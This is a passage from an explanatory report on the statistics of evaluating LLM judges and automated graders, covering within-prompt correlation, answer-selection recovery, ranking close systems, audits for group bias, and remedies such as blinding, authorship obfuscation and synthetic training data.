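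Cov(S, O) = Cov(S_p, O_p) + average covariance within prompts

Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a statement about correlations:

r = r_between × √(B_S × B_O) + r_within × √(W_S × W_O)

B is the share of a score's variance that lies between prompts, and W is the share within them. Solving this equation for r_between gives Robinson's equation.

In the invented example below, three prompts have four answers each. Each cell gives people's score and then the judge's.

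| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 9 | 9, 7 | 7, 9 | 7, 7 | 8, 8 |
| Medium | 6, 6 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Hard | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The judge matches people's average score for every prompt. But it always puts A and C first, while people like A and dislike C, so choosing the judge's favourite is no better than choosing at random. The scores have a variance of 6 between prompts and 1 within them, so the overall correlation is 6/7, or about 0.86. If all three prompts were of medium difficulty, the same judge's overall correlation would be zero.

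In a similar case from machine translation, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a program to predict a translation's quality from the original sentence alone, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. On Chinese-to-English data from a 2023 competition, it still ranked fourth by correlation with human scores, ahead of a GPT-4-based judge in seventh. It had presumably learned which sentences are hard to translate. When Perrella and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each sentence and averaged the results, the program fell to joint last and the GPT-4 judge rose to joint first.

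### How much can a judge gain by choosing?

Landesberg measured how much this hurts a developer who uses a judge to pick one of four answers. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. For each prompt, two answers came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100.

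Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula above, the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that chose between answers to the same prompt at random, but matched the reference scores equally well on differences between prompts, would still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

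Landesberg's main measure of success is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice scores 0.74 on average, so picking the best answer gains 0.16. In the study, the judge recovered 21% of the possible gain over random choice. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

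The within-prompt correlation, r_within, roughly predicts that recovery. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the judge never gives ties, an answer the judge scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is really r_within standard deviations above it, on average. Recovery would then equal r_within, which is 27% here.

Ties probably explain part of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a pilot on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

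It is also unclear whose scores the judge was agreeing with. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release without relabelling them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with reference scores from GPT-5, not people. Landesberg says the main judge was also GPT-5. If both descriptions are right, GPT-5 agreed only weakly with its own earlier scores, although its successor GPT-5.2 matched them closely. One of the descriptions may be wrong, since the judge in the earlier paper was the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. The arithmetic holds whoever supplied the reference scores, but the 21% probably does not measure agreement with people.

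Landesberg also tested five named judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery stays within about six points of the within-prompt correlation. The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. It can therefore still be useful for comparing judges on the same answers, but it is a poor guide to how well any one judge chooses, or to how judges compare when developers tested them on different prompts. GPT-5.2's lead may be partly due to a reference from its own model family.

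A test on 512 mathematics problems avoids the doubt about the reference, because each answer was either correct or incorrect. In this test, 70% of the reference variance was within prompts. The two correlations were closer together, as the formula would suggest, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts. Recovery was 30%.

The overall correlation can even improve while the judge's choices stay the same. Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to fit the reference better without changing the order of the scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed, because the same answers still came first.

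### Does comparing two answers directly help?

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still pick the better one when it compares them directly. When Landesberg had the main judge compare 7,000 pairs of answers this way, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. If two answers had tied scores but the reference favoured one, the judge picked that one more than three quarters of the time.

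Those recovery figures include 500 control pairs, in which one answer was deliberately bad. The judge got nearly all of them right, which inflates the results. A rough calculation shows by how much. If both methods captured all the gain available on the control pairs, those pairs account for at most 21% of the total available gain, because single scoring recovered only that much overall. Direct comparison then recovered at least 51% of the gain available on the ordinary pairs. So the control pairs make the exact figures unreliable, but they can't explain the improvement.

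Easy comparisons also distort tests with more answers. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart. Recovery is therefore informative only if the test answers are about as similar to each other as the ones the judge will choose between.

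The advantage of direct comparison did not clearly extend to choosing among four answers. When GPT-4.1 mini compared every answer with every other, it recovered 12%, versus 26% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 recovered 69% by comparison and 80% by separate scoring. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. In a larger test, recovery rose from 21% to 51% with comparison, but almost none of the 3,741 prompts had the full set of comparisons.

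Comparing answers can bias a judge. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues that comparison amplifies a judge's existing preferences, and tests judges on answers that look good but subtly depart from the instructions.

### Why are close systems harder to rank?

A similar problem arises when judges rank whole AI systems and some are much stronger than others. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings from eight automatic chatbot evaluations, most of which use LLM judges, with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes.

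They used Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share put in opposite orders. They calculated it for all pairs, and then only for pairs with close scores on the evaluation.

| Evaluation | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
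| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A τ of 0.87 means about 93% of pairs are in the right order. A τ of 0.20 means about 60% are, and guessing would get 50%. Researchers typically reported improvements of about two points on these evaluations, so they were relying on comparisons that the evaluations often got wrong.

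Some drop is unavoidable, because any noisy measure does worse on close pairs, and users' votes are also least decisive there. AlpacaEval's design may add to the difficulty, because it reports how often a system's answers beat those of one fixed reference model. If the reference is much stronger than two systems, neither wins often enough for their scores to separate them.

In machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a 2019 result in which the correlation between leading metrics and human judgments reached 0.9 across many systems but was sometimes negative among the best four. In web search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) treats as an open question whether LLM judges can reliably distinguish strong systems when the differences are small but meaningful.

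### When averages are the right measure

A developer comparing systems over many prompts does not need the judge to be right about every answer. If the judge's random error on one answer has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation of its average error over 5,000 prompts is about 0.3 points. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right figure for this purpose.

Judges agree with each other far more on averages than on single outputs. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges score 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. The average correlation between judges was 0.99 for their rankings of the models and 0.72 for their scores of single outputs. The 0.72 comes from one model's outputs on different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the judges would agree on the best answer to a single prompt.

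Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In one case, judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a business plan for a for-profit school tutoring company in China, and missed that the government had banned such businesses in 2021.

Averaging removes random errors, but it does not remove a bias that affects all of a system's answers, such as a preference for its style. Landesberg and Narayan found that a judge's raw averages ranked 91% of system pairs correctly. Yet in 50 repeated samples, the 95% confidence intervals around those averages never contained the true value. The 91% is also inflated, because one of the five systems was deliberately bad and appeared in four of the ten pairs. If the judge always ranked those four correctly, it ranked about 85% of the others correctly.

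Tests on single outputs can miss a judge's bias towards particular systems, so *JuStRank* (2025) tests judges directly on how they rank systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the models best at picking the better output are not always the most useful for ranking systems.

Recent judges still fall short on both single verdicts and rankings of systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. The judges' median agreement with people on single verdicts was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People disagree about many of these answers, so no judge could match every vote. Two judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as people did, two matched people on 30, and one matched them on only 21. This gap between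 judges shows that a developer can't assume that averaging over many answers will make a given judge's ranking reliable.

### Which figures does each use require?

The right test depends on what the developer will do with the scores. Landesberg covers the first two uses in the table, and the other two follow from how people use the scores.

| Use of the judge | Figures to report | What to test on |
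|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Agreement with people on the order of systems; bias for or against each system | Systems as close in quality as those being compared |
| Choosing an answer to one prompt | Within-prompt correlation, share of ties, how often the judge picks the best answer, recovery | Answers as similar as those it will choose between |
| Training a chatbot | Within-prompt correlation, share of ties | Several answers by that chatbot to each prompt |
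| Marking one essay | Typical error of a single mark, within-question correlation | Essays on the same question, at every level of quality |

Training a chatbot is like choosing between answers, because only differences between rewards for the same prompt affect what the chatbot learns. Landesberg did not run any training, so the 21% does not estimate how much a chatbot would improve. Marking essays requires more than putting them in the right order, since a grader that takes a point off every essay ranks students perfectly and still fails some who should pass. Errors can also cancel out across essays, as the effects of an author's name do across documents, and still affect each student's mark.

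Disagreement among human raters can make a judge look better than it is, so it helps to separate the outputs on which people agree from those on which they don't. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond correlation* that as the share of outputs with consistent human labels grows, judges agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough guide at best, because the same calculation predicts 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but the main judge recovered only 21% at a correlation of 0.27.

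## How can an audit tell group from quality?

An auditor can separate the effect of an author's group from the effect of quality by changing one and keeping the other fixed, for example by swapping the group label without changing the text. In real essays, group and quality vary together, so the auditor also needs a separate measure of quality. To test whether a group effect is a sensible response to uncertainty, the auditor can give the evaluator more evidence and see whether the effect shrinks.

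### Swap the labels on many documents

Every document should appear under every label, so that no group gets better documents. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, and found no reliable effect of the applicants' names. Yet in a smaller check with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points. In that sample, Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. In a like-for-like comparison, the gap fell to 0.01.

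The labels should include several names from each group, no name at all, and a neutral label such as "v2". Comparing two names from the same group shows how much scores move for reasons unrelated to the group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively white on the other. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the Black names by 3 percentage points overall, but it made different decisions about the two résumés in 3,643 pairs (15%), favouring the Black name in about 2,180 and the white name in about 1,460. Some of those differences may come from the particular names or, because the model judged each résumé only once, from chance.

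Repeating each request shows how much is chance. If repeated marks for one document have a standard deviation of s, and the auditor collects n marks under each label, then

standard error of the gap = s × √(2 / n)

With s at 0.25 points and 20 marks per label, a gap of up to about 0.16 could easily be chance. With 150 marks per label, that limit falls to about 0.06. Extra repeats give no information about other documents, so once the noise is small, it is better to use further requests on new texts.

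The auditor should report both the average gap and how much the gap varies between documents. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20, and chance alone would produce 0.08. The real effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.20² − 0.08²), or about 0.18, even if they average zero.

Picking out the most extreme documents is less reliable. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no significant average effect of surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes. Looking through the results afterwards, they noticed that one model had scored a weakened résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy", although both had scored 85 with the full résumé. Another model's scores differed by 23 points in favour of a disadvantaged group. A few such gaps could occur by chance among thousands of scores, and scoring the same résumés many more times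 would show whether these did.

An audit that finds no disparity should also report how small a disparity it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. When they added a difference of 0.50 places, the analysis estimated it at 0.48. When they added 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, which could not be distinguished from zero. The analysis could therefore have missed a real difference of 0.10 places.

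#### How the question changes the answer

Forcing an evaluator to choose between equal candidates can create a bias that would not otherwise exist. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had nine open models compare résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests. When the prompt forbade ties, the models appeared to select minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. They had mostly picked whichever candidate came first. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.

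Models sometimes choose arbitrarily even when they can declare a tie. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), most models picked one of two equally qualified candidates more than 10% of the time when the résumés contained demographic information. An audit that allows ties can also miss a small preference.

Another weakness of side-by-side comparisons is that models recognise them as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time, and 89% of their answers to an open question identified the request as a test of bias or fairness. The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, but a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference. Scoring one document at a time and averaging many scores makes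 the purpose less obvious and detects smaller differences.

An audit should count refusals to judge separately. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, models estimated how reliable a stranger's reports were, where 0.5 meant giving them no weight. At high reasoning effort, the model Luna answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of people described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess them, it trusted the Black people slightly more. For male professors, these two effects cancelled out. Luna gave no weight to 27% of the Black professor's reports and 10% of the white professor's, but its average trust in both was 0.77. If a grader gives a default middle mark when it avoids judging, its average marks could hide a difference between groups in the same way.

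A label swap cannot show whether an effect is larger than an uncertain reader could justify, and it misses cues in the writing. Chen and Xiao's résumés all listed the same languages, but the models still identified the intended ethnic background from the other text 76% of the time on average. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. The models seem to have made little use of what they inferred, since any shared effect on a 100-point suitability score was below 0.13 points. The judges' explanations seldom mention the cues that affect their scores, so they cannot be relied on to reveal them.

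### Compare scores with quality and group

For real essays, the auditor can use an independent measure of quality, such as marks from experts who don't know who the authors are, and fit a regression:

score = a + b × quality + c × group

Here "group" is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The slope b is the rise in score for each extra point of quality. The group term c is the extra score that the group coded 1 gets for work of the same quality. An accurate evaluator that ignores the group has a slope of 1 and a group term of 0.

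A weak slope with a large group term indicates that the evaluator is substituting the group for the text. If the evaluator follows Kelley's equation with λ at 0.5, and the group averages are one point apart, the slope b and the group term c are both 0.5. A weak slope with no group term suggests score compression. A slope near 1 with a large group term suggests that the evaluator reads the text well but adds a fixed bonus for one group.

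If the slope b is below 1 only because the evaluator relies on the group, then dividing the group term c by (1 − b) gives the difference in group averages implicit in its scores. A slope of 0.9 and a group term of 0.5 would give a difference of five points.

#### How a noisy quality measure creates a false group term

Errors in the experts' marks can make a perfect evaluator look biased. Suppose the groups' true averages are 6 and 5, with a spread of 1 within each group.

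| Evaluator | Error in experts' marks | Slope on quality | Group term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, ignores the group | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Perfect, ignores the group | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Perfect, ignores the group | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives the group half the weight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When two essays get the same human mark, the one from the stronger group is probably a little better, as with Gayed's TOEFL essays. A perfect evaluator would score that essay higher, and the regression would attribute the difference to the group.

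The last two rows are identical, so the auditor needs a second, independent set of expert marks to tell them apart, not more essays. If the two sets have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, half of the variation in marks within each group is error. The auditor can then divide the observed slope of 0.5 by that correlation to get the true slope of 1, and work out that error explains the whole group term.

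This correction handles random errors, but not a bias that the experts share. If the experts mark down a dialect and the evaluator copies them, the group term is zero despite the bias.

Another solution is to vary the quality of the documents deliberately. Roy and colleagues started with résumés that met every requirement for 14 jobs, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts agreed with the intended order of the versions 81% of the time on average. Because the researchers can put any name on any version, quality and group are unrelated.

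Their results also show why the auditor should collect scores as well as decisions. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it had three extra ones. But when the researchers asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. An audit of those decisions would find no effect of names, because the model would have shortlisted almost anyone.

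Constructed documents leave out many of the ways real authors' writing differs. An audit of a grader for real students therefore still needs real essays, even though their quality is hard to measure.

### Model the gap between judges and people

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a more elaborate regression called Bridge. It treats each rating as a rough sign of an underlying score and relates the judge's underlying score to people's:

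Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ × X

X is a measurable feature of the answer, such as its length. If γ is zero, the feature has no effect on the judge beyond its effect on people. The factor β accounts for the judge using a wider or narrower range of scores than people do, so Bridge can separate a compressed score range from a preference for a feature.

To fit the model, the auditor first finds the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from the judge's output probabilities or by running the judge many times. The auditor then converts those probabilities into one underlying score per answer. Finally, the auditor uses an ordinary statistical model to predict people's ratings from that score and the features, which gives an estimate and a significance test for each γ.

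Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, using about 2,780 rated answers and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. As a check, they lowered one judge's underlying scores by one point for each unit of a formatting feature, such as bold text. The estimate of γ for that feature fell by exactly 1, while the other estimates stayed the same.

None of their features described the author's group, but an auditor could add one. The result would need careful interpretation because Bridge predicts people's ratings from the judge's scores, the reverse of the regression above, so errors have the opposite effect. For the same two groups, a simple linear version of Bridge would give a γ of −1 to a judge that ignores the group but has a reading error of 1, as if the judge took a whole point off the stronger group. A judge that used the correct group prior would have a γ of 0.

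A group term of zero in Bridge therefore means that a given score predicts the same human rating for both groups. Equally good work could still get different scores depending on the group, which usually matters more when the score is used as a mark.

The same effect may explain why all six judges in the paper appeared to value length less than people did, a surprising result because earlier research had found that judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because they compared individual answers, while the earlier work compared whole systems. But if people tend to prefer longer answers, a judge that makes many random errors will seem to undervalue length even if it ignores length altogether.

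Bridge compares the judge only with the people who supplied the ratings, so it cannot detect a bias they share. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that omitting a relevant feature can distort the estimates, and that the estimates show associations but do not prove cause.

### Add evidence and see whether the gap shrinks

A sensible group prior should matter less as the evidence about the work improves. Similarly, *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) says that statistical discrimination may fade with better information about individuals. An evaluator that simply adds points for a famous university would probably keep adding them even as the evidence improves.

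The auditor can run the same label swap on three versions of each paper: the abstract alone, the full text, and the full text with a report from someone who has checked the results. The table shows a hypothetical case where the reading error is 1 for the abstract, 0.5 for the full text and 0.25 for the full text with the report, and where the group averages really are one point apart.

| Evidence | λ | Gap from a correct prior | Gap from a fixed shortcut | Difference in averages needed to justify a 0.5 gap |
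|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Full text | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Full text, results checked | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 8.5 |

When only the abstract is available, an auditor can't tell the two evaluators apart. With the checked text, a half-point gap would be justified only if the groups' papers differed by about 8.5 points on average on a ten-point scale. Almost no real groups differ that much, so the auditor could reject uncertainty as an excuse for the gap without knowing the exact group averages.

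Many evaluators will probably fall between the two. If an evaluator has gaps of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.36 at the three levels, plotting them against 1 − λ gives a straight line. The slope, 1, is the difference in averages that the evaluator assumes. The intercept, 0.30, is the gap that would remain even with perfect evidence.

The test works only if the extra evidence helps the evaluator judge quality. The auditor can check this with papers of known quality, for example by planting errors in some of them. If the scores for sound and flawed papers are no further apart with the full text than with the abstract, a constant gap between groups may only mean that the evaluator did not use the extra pages. A longer prompt might also weaken the label's influence, which would shrink the gap even if the evaluator judged quality no better. The auditor can test for this by adding the same amount of irrelevant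 text to the abstract and checking whether the gap still shrinks.

When an evaluator sorts work into "good" and "bad", somewhat better evidence can widen rather than narrow the gap that a mistaken prior causes, as in Escudé and colleagues' model. The auditor therefore needs at least one version with very strong evidence.

No published study appears to have run this test on a grader of essays, papers or chatbot answers. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) separates three influences on a language model's judgment: a source's identity, its past reliability and the quality of the current evidence. That is the right distinction, but the paper is about how much to believe a claim, not how to grade a text.

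The closest result comes from the trust experiments in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. Over twelve rounds, a model heard reports from the same person and learned after each round whether the report had been true. Everyone's reports were true 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 at first estimated a Black person's reliability at 0.90 and a white person's at 0.82. By the last four rounds, the gap was below 0.02. The paper reports gaps that small in four of the five model configurations it tested.

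This is how a prior should behave, but the evidence is thin. Three of the five configurations at first trusted almost nobody, so they had little or no gap to close. The researchers also told the models that their estimates would be scored for accuracy, which by itself changed some models' behaviour. And a person's track record is a different kind of evidence from the later pages of an essay.

### When nobody recorded the groups

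Many auditors have scores but no record of the authors' groups. American lenders face the same problem, because the law does not let them collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards. Regulators have instead estimated it from surnames and addresses, using census data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on such estimates in a car loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

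Guessing can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose two postcodes have 1,000 students each, and of the 2,000 students, half belong to group A and half to group B.

| Postcode | Share in group A | Overall pass rate | True pass rate, A | True pass rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| South | 20% | 50% | 58% | 48% |

The true pass rates are 69.2% for group A and 50.8% for group B, a gap of 18.4 points. An auditor who assigns each student to their most likely group compares all of North with all of South and gets a gap of 20 points. An auditor who counts each student in North as 80% A and 20% B, and does the reverse in South, gets only 12, because this method assumes that both groups in a postcode pass at the same rate. The neighbourhood model from the Los Angeles voting case makes the same assumption. If it were true here, the real gap would be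 12 points and the first auditor's estimate would be 8 points too high.

Adding more students from the same postcodes would not determine the gap between groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that combining a dataset of outcomes with a dataset of groups generally cannot determine the gap unless the variables they share, such as postcode, predict either group or outcome perfectly. They recommend reporting the full range of gaps that the data allow.

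With two groups, the calculation applies the Duncan–Davis bounds inside each postcode and adds up the results. In North, between none and all of the 200 B students could have passed. In South, there were 500 passes and only 200 A students, so between 300 and 500 of the 800 B students passed. Group B's overall pass rate is therefore between 30% and 70%, and group A's falls from 90% to 50% as B's rises. The gap could be anything from 20 points in favour of B to 60 in favour of A.

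Better clues narrow the range. If surnames and postcodes together sorted the students into two sets that were 95% A and 95% B, with the same pass rates of 70% and 50%, A's pass rate would have to be between 10 and 30 points higher than B's. The auditor could then be sure which group passed more often without knowing any individual's group.

Real clues are often too weak for that. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 American mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. They calculated ranges for the gap in approval rates between each racial group and the rest. Whether the clues were county, income or both, every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Adding income to county barely helped.

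A second test used genetic data as a proxy for race in 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The ranges were narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. They did not show the direction of the gap between white and Black patients.

Guessing an author's group from the essay is risky, because an unusual phrase can directly lower the score and also make the auditor guess that the author is not a native speaker. The guessed groups would then show a gap in scores even if the grader treated every real group alike. Asking a random sample of authors which group they belong to would be safer, provided that most of them answer.

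## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

Removing the author's name before grading is easy and barely lowers accuracy if the evaluator reads the work well. It fails when the text itself reveals the author or the author's group. Developers then have to reword the text, retrain the evaluator or collect better evidence, and some of these remedies can also remove something the evaluator was supposed to judge.

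### Remove the label

An evaluator can't respond to a university that isn't in its input, and blind review of papers relies on the same idea. *Prestige over merit* cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities significantly reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. The lower rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers had been overrating those authors or using a correct prior.

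Human reviewers often recognise senior authors even when their names are removed, and language models can do the same. *Prestige over merit* removed the authors' names from its ten *PNAS* papers, but GPT-4o mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended before the journal published the papers, but preprints and press coverage had already put the titles and names into that data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the authors.

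A conference can't easily do that, because the abstract is part of what it judges. The leak probably also helps famous authors most, since their work is more likely to circulate early and get press coverage. Blinding could then protect unknown authors from low expectations while famous authors still benefit from high ones. A developer can check for leaks by prompting the judge to name each paper's author, although a wrong answer doesn't prove that the judge can't infer the author's group.

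Blinding should also apply to everyone. In *Prestige over merit*, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the prompt named an author than when it named nobody. If that held more widely, a conference that made anonymity optional would disadvantage authors who chose it.

Telling the judge to be fair takes even less work than deleting names, but it is unreliable. Graders told to ignore style still penalised it, and *Prestige over merit* cites evidence that fairness instructions often reduce bias only superficially.

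### Reword the text

Even when names are removed, a judge can recognise its own answer by its style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether small changes in wording would make judges less likely to favour their own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their reasoning. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

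The most informative cases are those where the judge's own answer was wrong. Judges were more likely to choose these wrong answers if they identified them as their own in a separate test (correlation 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often.

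The edits do not seem to have worked by making the answers worse. They had much less effect when the judge was assessing other models' answers, and human raters found the original and edited versions equally good.

A more thorough disguise made the bias worse. When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, it recognised its own answer more often and favoured its own mistakes more. The judge could still tell the answers apart by their conclusions, and it preferred the one whose conclusion matched its own.

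A judge that believes the answer is B should prefer an explanation that concludes B, so that remaining preference is not a group assumption. If the belief is wrong, rewording can't correct it, but a reference answer or a better judge might.

Mahbub and Feng also restyled computer programs, with similar benefits. This remedy suits programs because a developer can run the same tests on both versions. Essays have no equivalent check, and a model that rewords a student's essay may also correct its grammar or blur its argument.

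### Add answers from under-represented groups

A grader may mark down a group's style because it was trained on few good answers in that style. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *BRIDGE the Gap*, using short science answers by Californian eighth-graders that human markers had scored 0, 1 or 2. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers. On a typical question, only about 4% of these students' answers received a 2.

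The researchers trained graders on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. The graders gave learners even fewer top marks, relative to other students, than the human markers had. Wang and colleagues measure the extra gap as

added gap = (U − M) for other students − (U − M) for learners

where U is the share of a group's answers that get an undeserved top mark and M is the share that miss a deserved one.

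One attempt to reduce this gap used GPT-4o to write new answers, each combining the content of a top answer by a student who was not an English learner with the style of a real learner's answer. A second model discarded any that did not look like a student's work. The table compares adding 20 of these answers to the training data with adding 20 of other kinds, averaged over the five questions.

| Answers added to the training data | Added gap, percentage points |
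|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Copies of learners' top answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of learners' top answers | 1.31 |
| More real top answers by learners | 0.90 |
| Other students' content in learners' style | 0.67 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point on every question. The gap shrank on four of the five questions and grew slightly on the fifth, but results varied a lot between training runs.

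The measure also can't show why the gap shrank. Adding top answers in learners' style may teach a grader to ignore that style, or it may just make the grader more likely to give learners top marks in general. In the second case, some weak learners would get undeserved top marks that offset the ones strong learners still miss. Reporting U and M separately would distinguish the two explanations.

A study at ETS shows how a remedy can reduce error for every group without making their treatment more equal. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays by students of one racial group and asked the models to guess the group, then write similar essays that would earn a given score. The researchers added the generated essays, except those based on white students' work, to 10,875 real essays.

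The grader's scores averaged 0.15 standard deviations above the human marks without the extra essays, and between 0.01 below and 0.06 above with them. Agreement with human markers stayed about the same. The extra essays worked about as well when the models had guessed the race wrongly.

White students' scores also moved closer to the human marks, even though the researchers had added no essays for them. The grader's error differed by at most 0.03 between any two groups before the change, and by 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. The new essays therefore reduced the grader's tendency to score everyone too high, but did not make its errors more similar across groups.

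A companion study, *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer benefit for Asian and Pacific Islander students. The researchers trained a separate grader for each of seven essay tasks. Graders trained only on students' essays tended to score this group too high, and adding GPT-generated essays to the training data reduced the error on all seven tasks. The evidence is limited because each test set contained at most about 43 of these students.

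The effect on agreement with human markers varied by task. On one task, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when the extra essays came from GPT-4o, but rose slightly when they came from GPT-4. No human had graded the generated essays. Each was given the score specified in its prompt, so if those scores are too high or too low for one group's style, the grader will learn a new error.

### Train on pairs that separate quality from style

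A developer can also train a reward model directly on the differences that should matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

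Other pairs carry a tie label, which tells the reward model to score both answers equally. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the penalty for a tied pair is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal. It rises to 1.13 if either answer leads by two points.

Equally good answers are hard to find, because rewriting an answer in another style can accidentally change its accuracy or clarity. To avoid this, Srivastava and colleagues took two existing answers and attached both to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the longer or better-formatted one doesn't deserve a higher score from the reward model.

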